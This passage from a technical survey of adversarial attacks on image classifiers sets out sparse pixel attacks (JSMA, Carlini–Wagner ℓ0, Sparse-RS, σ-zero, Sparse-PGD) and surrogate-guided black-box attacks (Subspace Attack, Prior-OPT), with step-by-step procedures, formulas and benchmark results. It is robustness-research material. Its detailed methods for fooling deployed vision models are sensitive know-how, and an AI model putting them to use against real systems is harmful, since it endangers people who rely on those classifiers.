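The gains were much smaller on adversarially trained models. With 1,000 queries, the success rate on ImageNet was 48.5% with an automatically chosen block size and 50.5% with the block size that had performed best overall, compared with 45.0% for ADBA. The corresponding rates on CIFAR-10 were 21.0%, 22.5% and 20.0%. Liu and colleagues used only 200 images per test, so the CIFAR-10 differences are well within what chance could produce.

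They also compared starting directions separately from the rest of the attack. The table gives success rates after 500 queries. The older search splits the image into fixed segments and ignores the patches.

| Starting direction | Vision transformer, patch search | Robust WideResNet-50, patch search | Robust WideResNet-50, older search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 70.5% | 42.0% | 16.5% |
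| All entries +1 | 75.5% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Image's own spectrum | 85.5% | 47.0% | 28.5% |
| Spectrum or coloured squares, whichever is closer | 85.5% | 50.5% | 37.0% |

On the vision transformer, the spectral start gained 15 points over Gaussian noise. On the robust network, it gained 5 points over Gaussian noise and only 2 over a start with every entry at +1. That uniform start brightens the whole image evenly, so it is the lowest-frequency pattern possible. With the older search, the uniform start beat Gaussian noise by 28.5 points on the robust network and also beat the spectral start. Smooth starting directions therefore still help on this robust model, but shaping them to the image's spectrum adds little, and how much they help depends heavily on the search that follows.

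## Choosing which pixels to change by their gradients

Sparse attacks change a few pixels, often as far as the range of valid colours allows, whereas a low-frequency perturbation changes almost every pixel a little. The attacker has to decide which pixels to change as well as what colours to give them, and many attacks use gradients to rank the pixels. The ranking is a rough guide, and in 2020 a random search that used no gradients beat the attacks that relied on this ranking. Even a good choice of pixels keeps only the ℓ0 distortion low, because each changed pixel usually has to change a lot.

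### From combinations to a ranking

There are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, and each choice needs its own search for the best colours. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, note that finding the perturbation with the fewest changes is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Ordinary PGD is also poorly suited to a limit on the number of changed pixels. If one perturbation changes only the first pixel and another changes only the second, their average changes both, so it breaks a one-pixel limit that each satisfies. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, attribute PGD's trouble in finding strong sparse perturbations to this lack of convexity. PGD₀, a version that returns to the permitted number of pixels after every step, tends to get stuck on a poor set of pixels.

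In a linear model the problem is easy, because the effects of the pixels add up. The attacker can work out how far each pixel could lower the margin on its own, sort the pixels by that amount and take the top k. For a pixel with colour values x_c between 0 and 1 and margin derivatives g_c, the largest possible drop is

Φ = Σ_c max( −g_c(1 − x_c), g_c x_c )

Each colour value moves to 1 if that lowers the margin and to 0 otherwise. One gradient and one sort replace the search through all the combinations. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) shows that this kind of ranking is optimal for a linear model whose inputs are all 0 or 1.

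Φ depends on how far a pixel's brightness can still change as well as on its gradient. Suppose an attacker may change two of three grey pixels, A, B and C, and the margin is 7. Per unit of brightness, A lowers the margin by 6, B by 5 and C by 4, so choosing by gradient selects A and B.

In one version of the example, the model is linear and pixels A, B and C start at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. Brightening A fully then lowers the margin by only 0.6, compared with 4.5 for B and 3.2 for C. In another version, all three pixels start at 0, but the effects of A and B partly overlap, so the margin is 7 − 6a − 5b − 4c + 5ab.

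| Pixels set to 1 | Margin if A is near its limit | Margin if A and B overlap |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (largest gradients) | 1.9 | 1 |
| A and C | 3.2 | −3 |
| B and C | −0.7 | −2 |

The model errs only when the margin falls below zero, so changing the pair with the largest gradients fails to cause an error both times. Ranking pixels by Φ solves the limit problem. To handle the overlap, the attack can recompute the gradient after changing A. B's gradient is then zero, so the attack changes C next.

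Recomputing the gradients does not help find pixels that are useful only together. Suppose two more pixels, D and E, add −d − e − 10de to the margin. Changing both would lower the margin to −5, which is lower than any pair in the table achieves, but an attack that picks one pixel at a time by its gradient would not choose either first.

### The saliency-map attack

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes the targeted Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes pixels in pairs. For each pair, JSMA adds the two pixels' derivatives of the target's score to get α, and their derivatives of all the other scores to get β. Among the pairs with α above zero and β below zero, it picks the one with the largest −αβ, sets both pixels to 1 and removes them from the search. It then computes new derivatives and picks the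 next pair.

The attack changes pixels in pairs because few single pixels both raise the target's score and lower the others. In Papernot and colleagues' example, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes combined, while a second has −0.5 and −6. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but their derivatives sum to α = 4.5 for the target and β = −5.9 for the other classes.

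JSMA succeeded in 97.1% of 270,000 targeted attacks on a LeNet network for MNIST, with a limit of 14.5% on the share of pixels changed. Successful attacks changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. A version that darkened pixels instead of brightening them succeeded only 64.7% of the time. Papernot and colleagues think that darkening pixels removes information the network needs to recognise any digit. It probably also matters that most of an MNIST image is already black, and JSMA's score doesn't account for how much a pixel can still change.

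JSMA recomputes its gradients after every pair, so it can handle overlaps like the one between A and B. But it never undoes a change to a pixel, even if later changes make that change useless. Its search over pairs also takes a lot of computation, which Carlini and Wagner calculated as around 2³⁶ operations per step for an Inception v3 image. Without the search over pairs, JSMA's success rate fell so sharply that they recorded it as failing on every ImageNet image.

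### Removing pixels instead of adding them

Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack works in the other direction, removing pixels until it can no longer succeed:

1. Run the ℓ2 version of the CW attack on the pixels that are still free, which gives an adversarial perturbation δ.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the CW loss f, at the adversarial image x + δ.
3. Freeze the pixel with the smallest product gᵢδᵢ, the one that has contributed least to reducing f, at its original value.
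4. Repeat, starting from the previous δ, until the ℓ2 attack fails. Return the last perturbation that worked.

The constant c starts very low, such as at 10⁻⁴, and doubles whenever the ℓ2 attack fails, up to a limit such as 10¹⁰. Reusing the previous δ saves a lot of computation, because the best perturbation changes little when the attack freezes one more pixel.

The table gives the mean number of changed pixels. Carlini and Wagner set no limit on that number and tested JSMA with derivatives of the raw scores and of the output probabilities.

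| Dataset and target class | CW ℓ0 | JSMA, raw scores | JSMA, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random | 16 | 56 | 45 |
| MNIST, hardest | 33 | 180 (98% success) | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 13 | 58 | 110 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 24 | 150 | 240 |
| ImageNet, any wrong class | 48 | failed | failed |
| ImageNet, random | 410 | failed | failed |

The CW attack succeeded on every image and changed between a third and a tenth as many pixels as JSMA. One advantage is that it evaluates a pixel after changing it, whereas JSMA predicts the effect of a large change from the slope at the pixel's current value. It also readjusts all the remaining pixels after each removal, so the improvement isn't due to better ranking alone. When Carlini and Wagner tested the gradient's contribution to the ranking by ignoring g and freezing the pixels with the smallest changes, the attack changed 1.5 times as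 many pixels.

Even the CW attack may change more pixels than necessary. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) reports a method that changed an average of 2.62 pixels per image on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, fewer than JSMA or the CW attack changed on the same images.

### A random search that beat the gradient attacks

Sparse-RS, an attack by Croce and colleagues, needs only the model's output scores. It starts by choosing k pixels at random and randomly setting each of their colour values to 0 or 1. At every step it swaps some of these pixels for others, gives the new ones random colours, and keeps the result only if the loss falls. It swaps many pixels at first and fewer later.

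On ImageNet, Croce and colleagues tested two ordinary networks on 500 images, allowing 50 changed pixels (about 0.1% of each image) and 10,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, they allowed 24 changed pixels and tested networks adversarially trained under the ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms. Each figure is the share of images the network misclassified, including those it got wrong without an attack.

| Attack | VGG-16, ImageNet | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ℓ2-trained, CIFAR-10 | ℓ1-trained, CIFAR-10 |
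|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA variant, exact gradients | 42.6% | 39.6% | – | – |
| JSMA variant, estimated gradients | 49.6% | 44.8% | – | – |
| PGD₀, exact gradients | 87.0% | 81.2% | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| PGD₀, estimated gradients | 61.4% | 51.8% | – | – |
| Sparse-RS, no gradients | 98.2% | 95.8% | 85.7% | 81.0% |

The JSMA variant ranks single pixels by the gradient of one overall loss. It did better with noisy estimates of that gradient than with exact ones, so following the exact ranking closely evidently helped little. PGD₀ did much better with exact gradients, so they contained useful information, but it still performed worse than the random search.

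The random search had a smaller lead when Croce and colleagues limited how many colour values could change instead of how many pixels. With 50 values allowed on the ResNet-50, Sparse-RS reached 88.8% and PDPGD, the best white-box attack, reached 87.2%, a difference of eight images. Another white-box attack, the ℓ0 version of FMN, reached 77.6%. PDPGD and FMN are at some disadvantage in this test because they try to change as few values as possible, not to succeed within a fixed limit.

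Random search can work because the attacker doesn't need the k best pixels, only k fairly good ones. For a linear model with d inputs that are each 0 or 1, Croce and colleagues prove that swapping one input at a time finds k of the m most useful inputs in an expected number of queries below

(d − k) · k · (ln k + 2) / (m − k)

With d = 50,176, k = 50 and m = 5,000, this is about 3,000 queries, compared with 50,176 to measure every input separately. The theorem therefore explains why Sparse-RS needs relatively few queries. It doesn't explain why Sparse-RS beats the gradient attacks, because a white-box attacker facing a linear model could find the best set with one gradient. That lead must come from the nonlinearity of real networks or from flaws in the gradient attacks.

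### Two later gradient attacks

Later gradient attacks could revise which pixels they changed throughout the run. An older way to encourage sparsity is to limit the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation, which is convex and often leads to few changes, though Zhong and Liu point out that it doesn't guarantee this. The optimiser also matters, according to *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026). An attack called AFW, run with a norm of p = 1.01, changed fewer entries on most models than a PGD attack designed for ℓ1. Both attacks generally changed more entries on adversarially trained models.

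σ-zero instead minimises a smooth approximation of the number of changed entries:

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

An unchanged entry counts as 0, a change of 0.01 as 0.09, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.5 as 0.996. The derivative of this sum pushes a change of 0.02 towards zero more than a thousand times as hard as a change of 0.5. The attack therefore tends to remove small changes and barely shrinks large ones.

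The approximation alone would leave many tiny changes in place, so σ-zero also has a threshold, τ, which starts at 0.3. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the misclassification loss plus the approximate count, divided by the number of entries.
2. Divide the gradient by its largest entry and take a step against it, keeping the pixel values valid.
3. Reset every change smaller than τ to zero.
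4. Raise τ slightly if the image is adversarial, and lower it slightly if it is not.

The steps shrink over the run, as in DDN and FMN, and the attack returns the successful perturbation with the fewest changes. Cinà and colleagues report that, with 1,000 iterations on 18 models, σ-zero beat every competing sparse attack in success rate, number of changes and efficiency. To match, they gave Sparse-RS 2,000 queries, a fifth as many as Croce and colleagues had allowed.

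Sparse-PGD changes at most k pixels, where k is fixed in advance. It represents the perturbation as δ = p · m, where p holds a proposed colour change for every pixel and the mask m is 1 for the k selected pixels and 0 for the others. The attack updates p with the sign of the gradient, as PGD does under ℓ∞, and restricts p only to keep the colours in the valid range.

A mask of zeros and ones has no useful derivative, so Sparse-PGD keeps a continuous score for each pixel and selects the k pixels with the highest scores. It changes these scores in proportion to the gradient times the proposed colour change. The CW attack uses the same kind of product to choose which pixels to freeze, but Sparse-PGD can reselect a pixel it has dropped. If the selection stays the same for three iterations without success, Sparse-PGD draws new random scores.

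Multiplying by the mask also gives p a gradient only at the selected pixels, so the others keep their colours. Zhong and Liu therefore add a second version that replaces the mask with the continuous scores when it updates p, which lets unselected pixels improve before the attack tries them. This version explores more, but the masked version makes better use of the current selection, and Zhong and Liu run both with Sparse-RS in an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack.

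### Results on standard and robust models

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared these attacks at equal limits on the number of changed pixels, with 10,000 iterations or queries each. The table gives the percentage of images that the model still classified correctly, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The Sparse-PGD column shows the better of its two versions. GreedyPixel orders the pixels only once, using the gradient at the original image. GRS, the paper's own attack, combines gradients with random search.

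| Model | Pixels | GreedyPixel | σ-zero | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 5 | 61.1 | 26.7 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained (Gowal) | 20 | 49.3 | 23.3 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2-trained (Sehwag) | 20 | 58.4 | 26.9 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on Sparse-PGD (sAT) | 20 | 73.5 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 50 | 42.2 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
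| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 (Salman) | 50 | 34.1 | 8.1 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 7.7 |
| ImageNet, robust transformer (XCiT) | 50 | 58.6 | 37.2 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 26.4 |

GreedyPixel's results are the clearest evidence against ranking the pixels only once, at the start. It left 49.3% of images correctly classified on the ℓ∞-trained network, compared with 7.2% for random search. σ-zero's figures somewhat understate its performance, because it minimises the number of changed colour values and has no pixel limit. It still did better than both Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS on the robust ResNet-50.

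Sparse-PGD was stronger on five of the 12 CIFAR-10 models and Sparse-RS on seven. A Sparse-PGD iteration also takes about three times as much computation as a Sparse-RS query, which favours Sparse-RS.

On all four convolutional ImageNet networks, Sparse-RS was the stronger attack when it could change 20 pixels, and Sparse-PGD was stronger with 100. On the robust ResNet-50, for example, Sparse-PGD left 27.2% of images correctly classified with 20 pixels and Sparse-RS left 19.8%, but with 100 pixels the figures were 4.5% and 5.7%. A likely reason is that with a higher limit, Sparse-PGD can tolerate more badly chosen pixels, while Sparse-RS has more pixels to find by random search. On the transformer, Sparse-PGD was stronger at every limit.

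The network trained on Sparse-PGD's perturbations looks robust when tested only with gradient attacks. It correctly classified 75.0% of images under Sparse-PGD, but only 35.2% under the gradient-free Sparse-RS. This supports Zhong and Liu's decision to include a gradient-free attack in their ensemble.

### How well gradients rank pixels

The same paper measured directly how well gradients predict the effect of changing a pixel. It ran a search on each model, stopped it before step 1,000, and took 64 images on which the search had not yet succeeded. It then tried every possible additional pixel and compared the actual change in the margin with the linear prediction, −Φ. The table shows the pixels that the gradient ranked in the top 0.1%.

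| Model | Predicted change in margin | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained (Gowal) | −0.461 | −0.072 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2-trained (Sehwag) | −0.564 | −0.110 |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-18 (Salman) | −0.074 | +0.020 |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 (Wong) | −0.079 | +0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, changing the top-ranked pixels lowered the margin more than changing the average pixel did, but by less than a fifth of the predicted amount. On ImageNet, changing the top-ranked pixels made the attack worse on average. The measurements cover only images that had survived hundreds of attack steps, so the ranking may work better on easier images or early in a run.

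Curvature explains the errors, because a changed pixel can move across the whole colour range, and its gradient may shrink or even reverse over that distance. Let λ be the largest rate at which the gradient for a pixel's three colour values can change as those values move. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* proves that the linear prediction can be wrong by up to 3λ/2, so the gradient guarantees an improvement only if Φ is larger than that. Interactions between pixels seem to matter less, since the effect of swapping one pixel for another correlated at 0.95 or higher with the sum of the two separate effects.

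At least on ImageNet, gradients can be used to predict the effect of removing a changed pixel from the perturbation better than the effect of adding a new one. On four robust models, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for removing a pixel and 0.06 to 0.12 for adding one. This gap is consistent with Carlini and Wagner's success with removing pixels instead of adding them, although these models are much newer than theirs.

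GRS uses these findings. Like Sparse-RS, it swaps pixels and keeps a swap only if the margin falls, but it draws the pixels with probabilities based on their gradient scores. It follows the score ranking loosely when adding pixels and more closely when removing them. New pixels get the colour indicated by the signs of the gradient. The attack doesn't try the same pixel again until it has accepted a swap.

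Removing parts of the attack shows how much each use of the gradient contributes. These tests used an earlier version of GRS that performs equally well on CIFAR-10. The figures are again the percentages of images still classified correctly.

| Version | Standard | ℓ∞-trained (Gowal) | ℓ2-trained (Sehwag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 5.8 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Random pixels, colours from the gradient | 6.4 | 4.8 | 7.6 |
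| Pixels from the gradient, random colours | 6.7 | 5.4 | 8.8 |
| Random pixels and colours | 7.1 | 7.5 | 12.2 |

On these three models, the gradient helped slightly more by setting the colours than by choosing the pixels. Checking each swap mattered far more than either. When GRS accepted every swap, the share of images still classified correctly rose from 6.0% to 17.5% on the standard model and from 4.6% to 26.1% on the ℓ∞-trained one. Sparse-PGD also accepts all its steps, which helps explain how a random search could match it.

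A calculation in the same paper shows the value of checking whether each step helps. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, and an attack succeeds only if at least ten of them are among the 20 it may change. If the gradient gives no information about which pixels are helpful, an attack that accepts every step has less than one chance in 70 million of succeeding at any given step. A random search that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps on average.

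### The cost under the other norms

Like other restrictions, limiting an attack to some of the pixels usually increases the least ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distortion it needs, even if the pixels are chosen perfectly. The table shows the size of this increase for a linear model, assuming that the gradient's entries are normally distributed and that no pixel reaches its limit. Distortions are relative to those of an attack that may change every entry of the input.

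| Entries that may change | Least ℓ2 distortion | Least ℓ∞ distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% by gradient | 1.5 times | 3.9 times |
| Random 10% | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| Top 1% by gradient | 3.4 times | 28 times |
| Random 1% | 10 times | 100 times |

Choosing entries by gradient is much cheaper than choosing them at random, especially if a few entries hold most of the gradient.

Sparse perturbations are far larger in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms than perturbations that may change every pixel. If Sparse-RS gives random extreme colours to 50 pixels, the perturbation typically has an ℓ2 length of at least 6, and some colour values change by more than 0.5. Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attacks on ImageNet needed a mean ℓ2 distortion of only 0.32 when minimising ℓ2, and a mean ℓ∞ distortion of 0.004 when minimising ℓ∞. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (2019) found that an attack with an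 ℓ∞ limit needed only about 12% as much perturbation as one that changed a single pixel. Its ℓ∞ and ℓ0 results also differed enough that robustness to ℓ∞ attacks could not be used as a measure of robustness to ℓ0 attacks.

Sparse perturbations are also easy to notice. Croce and colleagues describe their perturbations as visible, though the content of the image stays recognisable, and Carlini and Wagner could see their ℓ0 perturbations on MNIST but hardly any of their ℓ2 ones. Software can detect sparse perturbations too. *USAD* (2026) tested a statistical detector on Sparse-PGD perturbations of 10, 20, 50 and 100 pixels and on attacks with an ℓ1 limit. The detector's power was 1.000, the maximum, in nearly every setting. A limit on the number of pixels makes most sense when the attacker can reach only a few of them, as with a sticker on a road sign or broken pixels in a display.

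## Searching along a surrogate model's gradients

A white-box attacker gets every entry of g from one backward pass through the network, but a black-box attacker has to measure the gradient one direction at a time. A large number of dimensions is therefore a much bigger obstacle for a black-box attack than for any white-box attack. Surrogate models can suggest useful directions to measure. With a good surrogate, one of these directions can be more useful than a thousand random ones, but an attack that searches only along them can get stuck.

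### What each query measures

Suppose the target returns its scores, so that the attacker can compute a loss L. To measure the slope of L in a direction u of unit length, the attacker compares the loss at x with the loss a small distance σ away:

u·g ≈ ( L(x + σu) − L(x) ) / σ

Each new direction requires at least one more query. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) calculate that one complete gradient of Inception v3 takes 268,204 queries, one for each input entry and one for the unperturbed image. PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

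Attackers therefore measure only q directions, with q much smaller than the number of dimensions d. If these directions are perpendicular, the best estimate of the direction of the gradient g is its projection onto their span. The cosine between this estimate and g is higher when g lies closer to the span, and for random directions it is about √(q/d). With d = 150,528, 200 queries give a cosine of 0.036, and a cosine of 0.1 takes about 1,500 queries.

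An attack can succeed with a poor estimate of the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues ran the fast gradient sign method with the correct signs for a random 20% of the gradient's entries and random signs for the rest. In a linear model, such a step has on average a fifth of the effect of a step with every sign correct. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, the attack still fooled the network on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images.

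The formula also shows when narrowing the search saves queries. If the attacker draws q random directions from a k-dimensional subspace that has alignment a with the gradient, the cosine is about a·√(q/k), for q up to k. This exceeds the full-space value, √(q/d), whenever a is greater than √(k/d), the alignment of a random subspace of the same size. A random subspace therefore saves no queries, because its lower alignment cancels the benefit of having fewer dimensions. Low-frequency subspaces have alignment well above √(k/d), which explains much of their query savings. Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization*, likewise search a coarse grid of at most 972 values on ImageNet, because their optimiser is impractical in the full space.

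An estimate restricted to V can never have a cosine above a, however many queries the attacker makes. A full-space estimate reaches that cosine after about a²d queries, so the restriction helps most when the attacker can make only a few queries per gradient.

### Using what the attacker already knows

Ilyas and colleagues show that NES, which estimates gradients from random directions, is nearly equivalent to least squares. Least squares gives the smallest error when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. To do better, the attacker needs some advance information about the gradient, called a prior.

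They found two priors that require no other model. Gradients at successive steps of an attack have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the last estimate is a good starting point for the next. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so the attacker can estimate the gradient over square tiles instead of single pixels. Their bandit attack keeps a running estimate of the gradient, corrects it with two queries at each step, and then takes a PGD step along it. The table gives their results for Inception v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries.

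| Attack | ℓ∞ failures | ℓ∞ mean queries, own successes | ℓ∞ mean queries, NES successes | ℓ2 failures | ℓ2 mean queries, own successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Bandits, time prior | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 | 30.4% | 2,690 |
| Bandits, time and tile priors (Bandits-TD) | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 | 15.5% | 1,858 |

Under ℓ∞, the attack with the time prior needed 30% fewer queries than NES on the images that NES could solve. It seems to save none if each attack's mean covers its own successes, because it also succeeded on many images that NES failed on, and those took many queries. Adding tiles, which narrow the search space, lowered both the failure rate and the number of queries.

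### The Subspace Attack

*Subspace Attack* first tested whether a randomly chosen subspace would suffice for the search. It ran the bandit method against a wide residual network (WRN) on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, drawing search directions from a random subspace and stopping at 2,000 queries. The failure rate and the number of queries barely changed between 500 and 2,000 dimensions. At 2,000 dimensions, the attack failed on about 10% of images, about the same as in the full 3,072-dimensional space.

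According to the paper, this suggests that the problem has fewer dimensions than it appears to. A simpler explanation, from the linear calculation, is that random subspaces should perform the same as the full space on any model. Under either explanation, shrinking the space was not enough to improve the attack.

Surrogate gradients did help. The paper added the gradients of nine networks of other designs to the search space, one by one. The WRN's true gradient lay closer to this space than to one spanned by the same number of random directions, and the attack failed less often.

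The final attack doesn't compute all the surrogate gradients at each step. It keeps a running estimate ĝ, as the bandit attack does, and repeats the following steps:

1. Pick one surrogate at random and compute its gradient u at the current image, with part of the surrogate switched off by dropout.
2. Query the target twice, a short distance along ĝ + τu and ĝ − τu, each scaled to unit length.
3. Add a multiple of u to ĝ, in proportion to the difference between the two losses.
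4. Take an ℓ∞ PGD step, using the sign of ĝ in place of the sign of the true gradient.

If a surrogate's gradient points the wrong way, the difference in step 3 is negative and the attack subtracts u instead. Dropout removes 5% of the surrogate at first, and this share rises by one percentage point per step to 50%, so the attack begins with gradients close to the surrogate's own and tries more varied ones if it hasn't succeeded. In some networks, dropout also removes whole blocks of layers. The gradient estimate is restricted to the span of the surrogate gradients, but δ itself can leave that span because step 4 uses only signs.

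The table compares this attack with Bandits-TD on untargeted ℓ∞ attacks. The distortion limit was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. Each attack was allowed at most 10,000 queries per image, on 1,000 images. Query counts include only successful attacks.

| Target | Bandits-TD: mean, median queries | Bandits-TD failures | Subspace Attack: mean, median queries | Subspace Attack failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
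| WRN, CIFAR-10 | 713, 266 | 1.2% | 392, 60 | 0.3% |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-10 | 1,160, 610 | 1.2% | 555, 184 | 0.7% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 887, 222 | 4.2% | 462, 96 | 1.1% |
| PNAS-Net, ImageNet | 1,437, 552 | 12.1% | 680, 160 | 4.2% |
| SENet, ImageNet | 1,055, 300 | 6.4% | 456, 66 | 1.9% |
| Adversarially trained Inception v3 | 931, 270 | 3.2% | 607, 96 | 2.6% |

The attack roughly halved the mean number of queries on the undefended networks and failed less often, so easier images can't explain the lower means. The medians fell further, which suggests that surrogates help most on images that are already fairly easy. On ImageNet, Bandits-TD already searched a reduced space of 50-by-50 images, so the gain from the surrogate is in addition to the gain from tiles.

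The Subspace Attack has an advantage in this comparison because it uses surrogate models and Bandits-TD does not, but the surrogates were modest. For CIFAR-10, they were an AlexNet and four VGG networks trained on only 2,000 images that the target had not seen. For ImageNet, they were three small ResNets trained on 75,000 images.

The gains were smaller in two harder settings. On the adversarially trained network, attacked with ordinary surrogates, the mean number of queries fell by a third, and the number of failures differed by only six images. In targeted attacks on the WRN, with up to 50,000 queries, the mean fell from 5,003 to 4,360 and the failure rate from 6.3% to 4.4%.

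### How far to trust a surrogate

The Subspace Attack learns how useful each direction is as it goes along. An attacker can also estimate the surrogate's quality first and decide how heavily to rely on it. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, query random directions that lean towards the surrogate's unit gradient v:

uᵢ = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · ξᵢ

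where ξᵢ is a random unit vector perpendicular to v. The weight λ runs from 0, which ignores the surrogate, to 1, which uses nothing else. The attack multiplies each uᵢ by the slope measured along it and averages the results.

The best λ depends on a, the cosine between v and the true gradient, and on q and d. Cheng and colleagues derive it exactly:

- λ = 0 if a² ≤ 1/(d + 2q − 2)
- λ = 1 if a² ≥ (2q − 1)/(d + 2q − 2)
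- in between, λ rises with a.

With d = 150,528 and q = 200, the limits are a = 0.0026 and a = 0.051. The lower limit is the typical cosine of a single random direction. At the upper limit, the surrogate's gradient is about √2 times as well aligned as an estimate from 200 random directions. Above it, the attack returns v without making the 200 queries. Two gradients with a cosine of 0.051 are nearly perpendicular, so even a surrogate that looks poor can be worth following for a step.

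To estimate a, the attacker needs the slope along v, which takes one extra query, and the length of the true gradient. The squared slope along a random unit direction is, on average, 1/d of the gradient's squared length. The attacker can therefore estimate the squared length by measuring the slopes along a few random directions, averaging their squares and multiplying by d. Cheng and colleagues save queries by updating this estimate only occasionally, since the length usually changes slowly.

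### When the target returns only a label

If the target returns only its top label, small changes to the image usually don't change the output. One solution is to search for the direction θ that minimizes R(θ), the distance from x along θ at which the label becomes wrong. R varies smoothly where the decision boundary is smooth, so it has a gradient there, but measuring a single value of R takes a binary search with many queries.

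Sign-OPT, an earlier attack, avoids most of those searches. It turns the ray slightly towards a random direction u, keeps the distance at R(θ), and queries the model for the label. If the label is still correct, the boundary is further away along the new ray; otherwise it is closer. One query thus gives the sign of the slope along u but not its size.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, add surrogate gradients to this search. They need the gradient of the surrogate's own R, but they can't differentiate through the binary search that finds R. So they find where the ray crosses the surrogate's boundary and take the gradient of the surrogate's margin with respect to θ at that point. They prove that this gradient is proportional to the gradient of R if the margin is smooth and is still changing along the ray where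 it crosses zero.

At each step, the attack combines s surrogate gradients with q − s random directions and makes them all perpendicular, starting with the surrogates'. The best estimate within their span is again the projection of the true gradient. For one surrogate with cosine a, exact projection gives an estimate with a cosine of about

√( a² + (1 − a²)(q − 1)/(d − 1) )

With d = 150,528, q = 200 and a = 0.1, the cosine is 0.106, compared with 0.036 for random directions alone. Nearly all of the improvement comes from one direction, the surrogate's gradient. On a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, the same surrogate raises the cosine only from 0.255 to 0.272, because 200 random directions already cover a much larger fraction of the space.

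Exact projection requires a binary search for every direction, so Ma and colleagues propose two approximations:

- **Prior-Sign-OPT** measures only signs. It adds up all the directions, each with a weight of +1 or −1.
- **Prior-OPT** uses signs to combine the random directions into one vector. It then uses binary searches to measure the slopes along this vector and along each surrogate gradient, and weights them by those slopes.

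They derive the expected cosine of Sign-OPT and Prior-Sign-OPT, and upper and lower bounds for Prior-OPT. For large d, Sign-OPT's is about √(2q/(πd)), or 80% of what exact projection achieves. With one surrogate, the other two are approximately

Prior-Sign-OPT: (1/√q) · [ a + (q − 1) · √(1 − a²) · √(2/(πd)) ]

Prior-OPT: √( a² + (1 − a²) · 2q/(πd) )

The table applies these results to d = 150,528 and q = 200.

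| Surrogate's cosine to the truth | Sign-OPT (no surrogate) | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT | Exact projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.036 |
| 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.038 |
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.104 | 0.106 |
| 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.501 | 0.501 |

Prior-Sign-OPT gives the surrogate the same weight as each of the 199 random directions, so it loses most of the benefit of a good surrogate. Even with a perfect surrogate, the estimated gradient would have a cosine of only 0.071 with the true gradient. Ma and colleagues calculate that, on CIFAR-10 images, Prior-Sign-OPT is worse than Sign-OPT once the surrogate's cosine exceeds about 0.61, because the random directions then add mostly noise. Prior-OPT comes close to exact projection at every level of surrogate quality.

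In theory, Prior-OPT beats Sign-OPT if the surrogate's cosine is above about √(2/(πd)), or 0.002 here, which is no better than an average random direction's. But this assumes both methods test the same number of directions and ignores the queries used by binary searches. With one surrogate, Prior-OPT needs two binary searches per estimate. If each takes 20 queries, Sign-OPT could use those 40 queries to test 40 more random directions, and Prior-OPT would then need a surrogate cosine of at least about 0.013 to beat it.

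### Distortion after a fixed number of queries

Ma and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images per network, with q = 200. The table gives mean ℓ2 distortions for untargeted attacks after 2,000 and 10,000 queries. The means cover every image because these attacks, like the boundary attack, start from a misclassified image and reduce the distortion.

| Target | Surrogate | Sign-OPT (no surrogate) | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
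|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | 21.2, 4.75 | 18.7, 3.02 | 7.1, 2.16 |
| Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 48.2, 8.79 | 42.4, 5.84 | 18.1, 4.03 |
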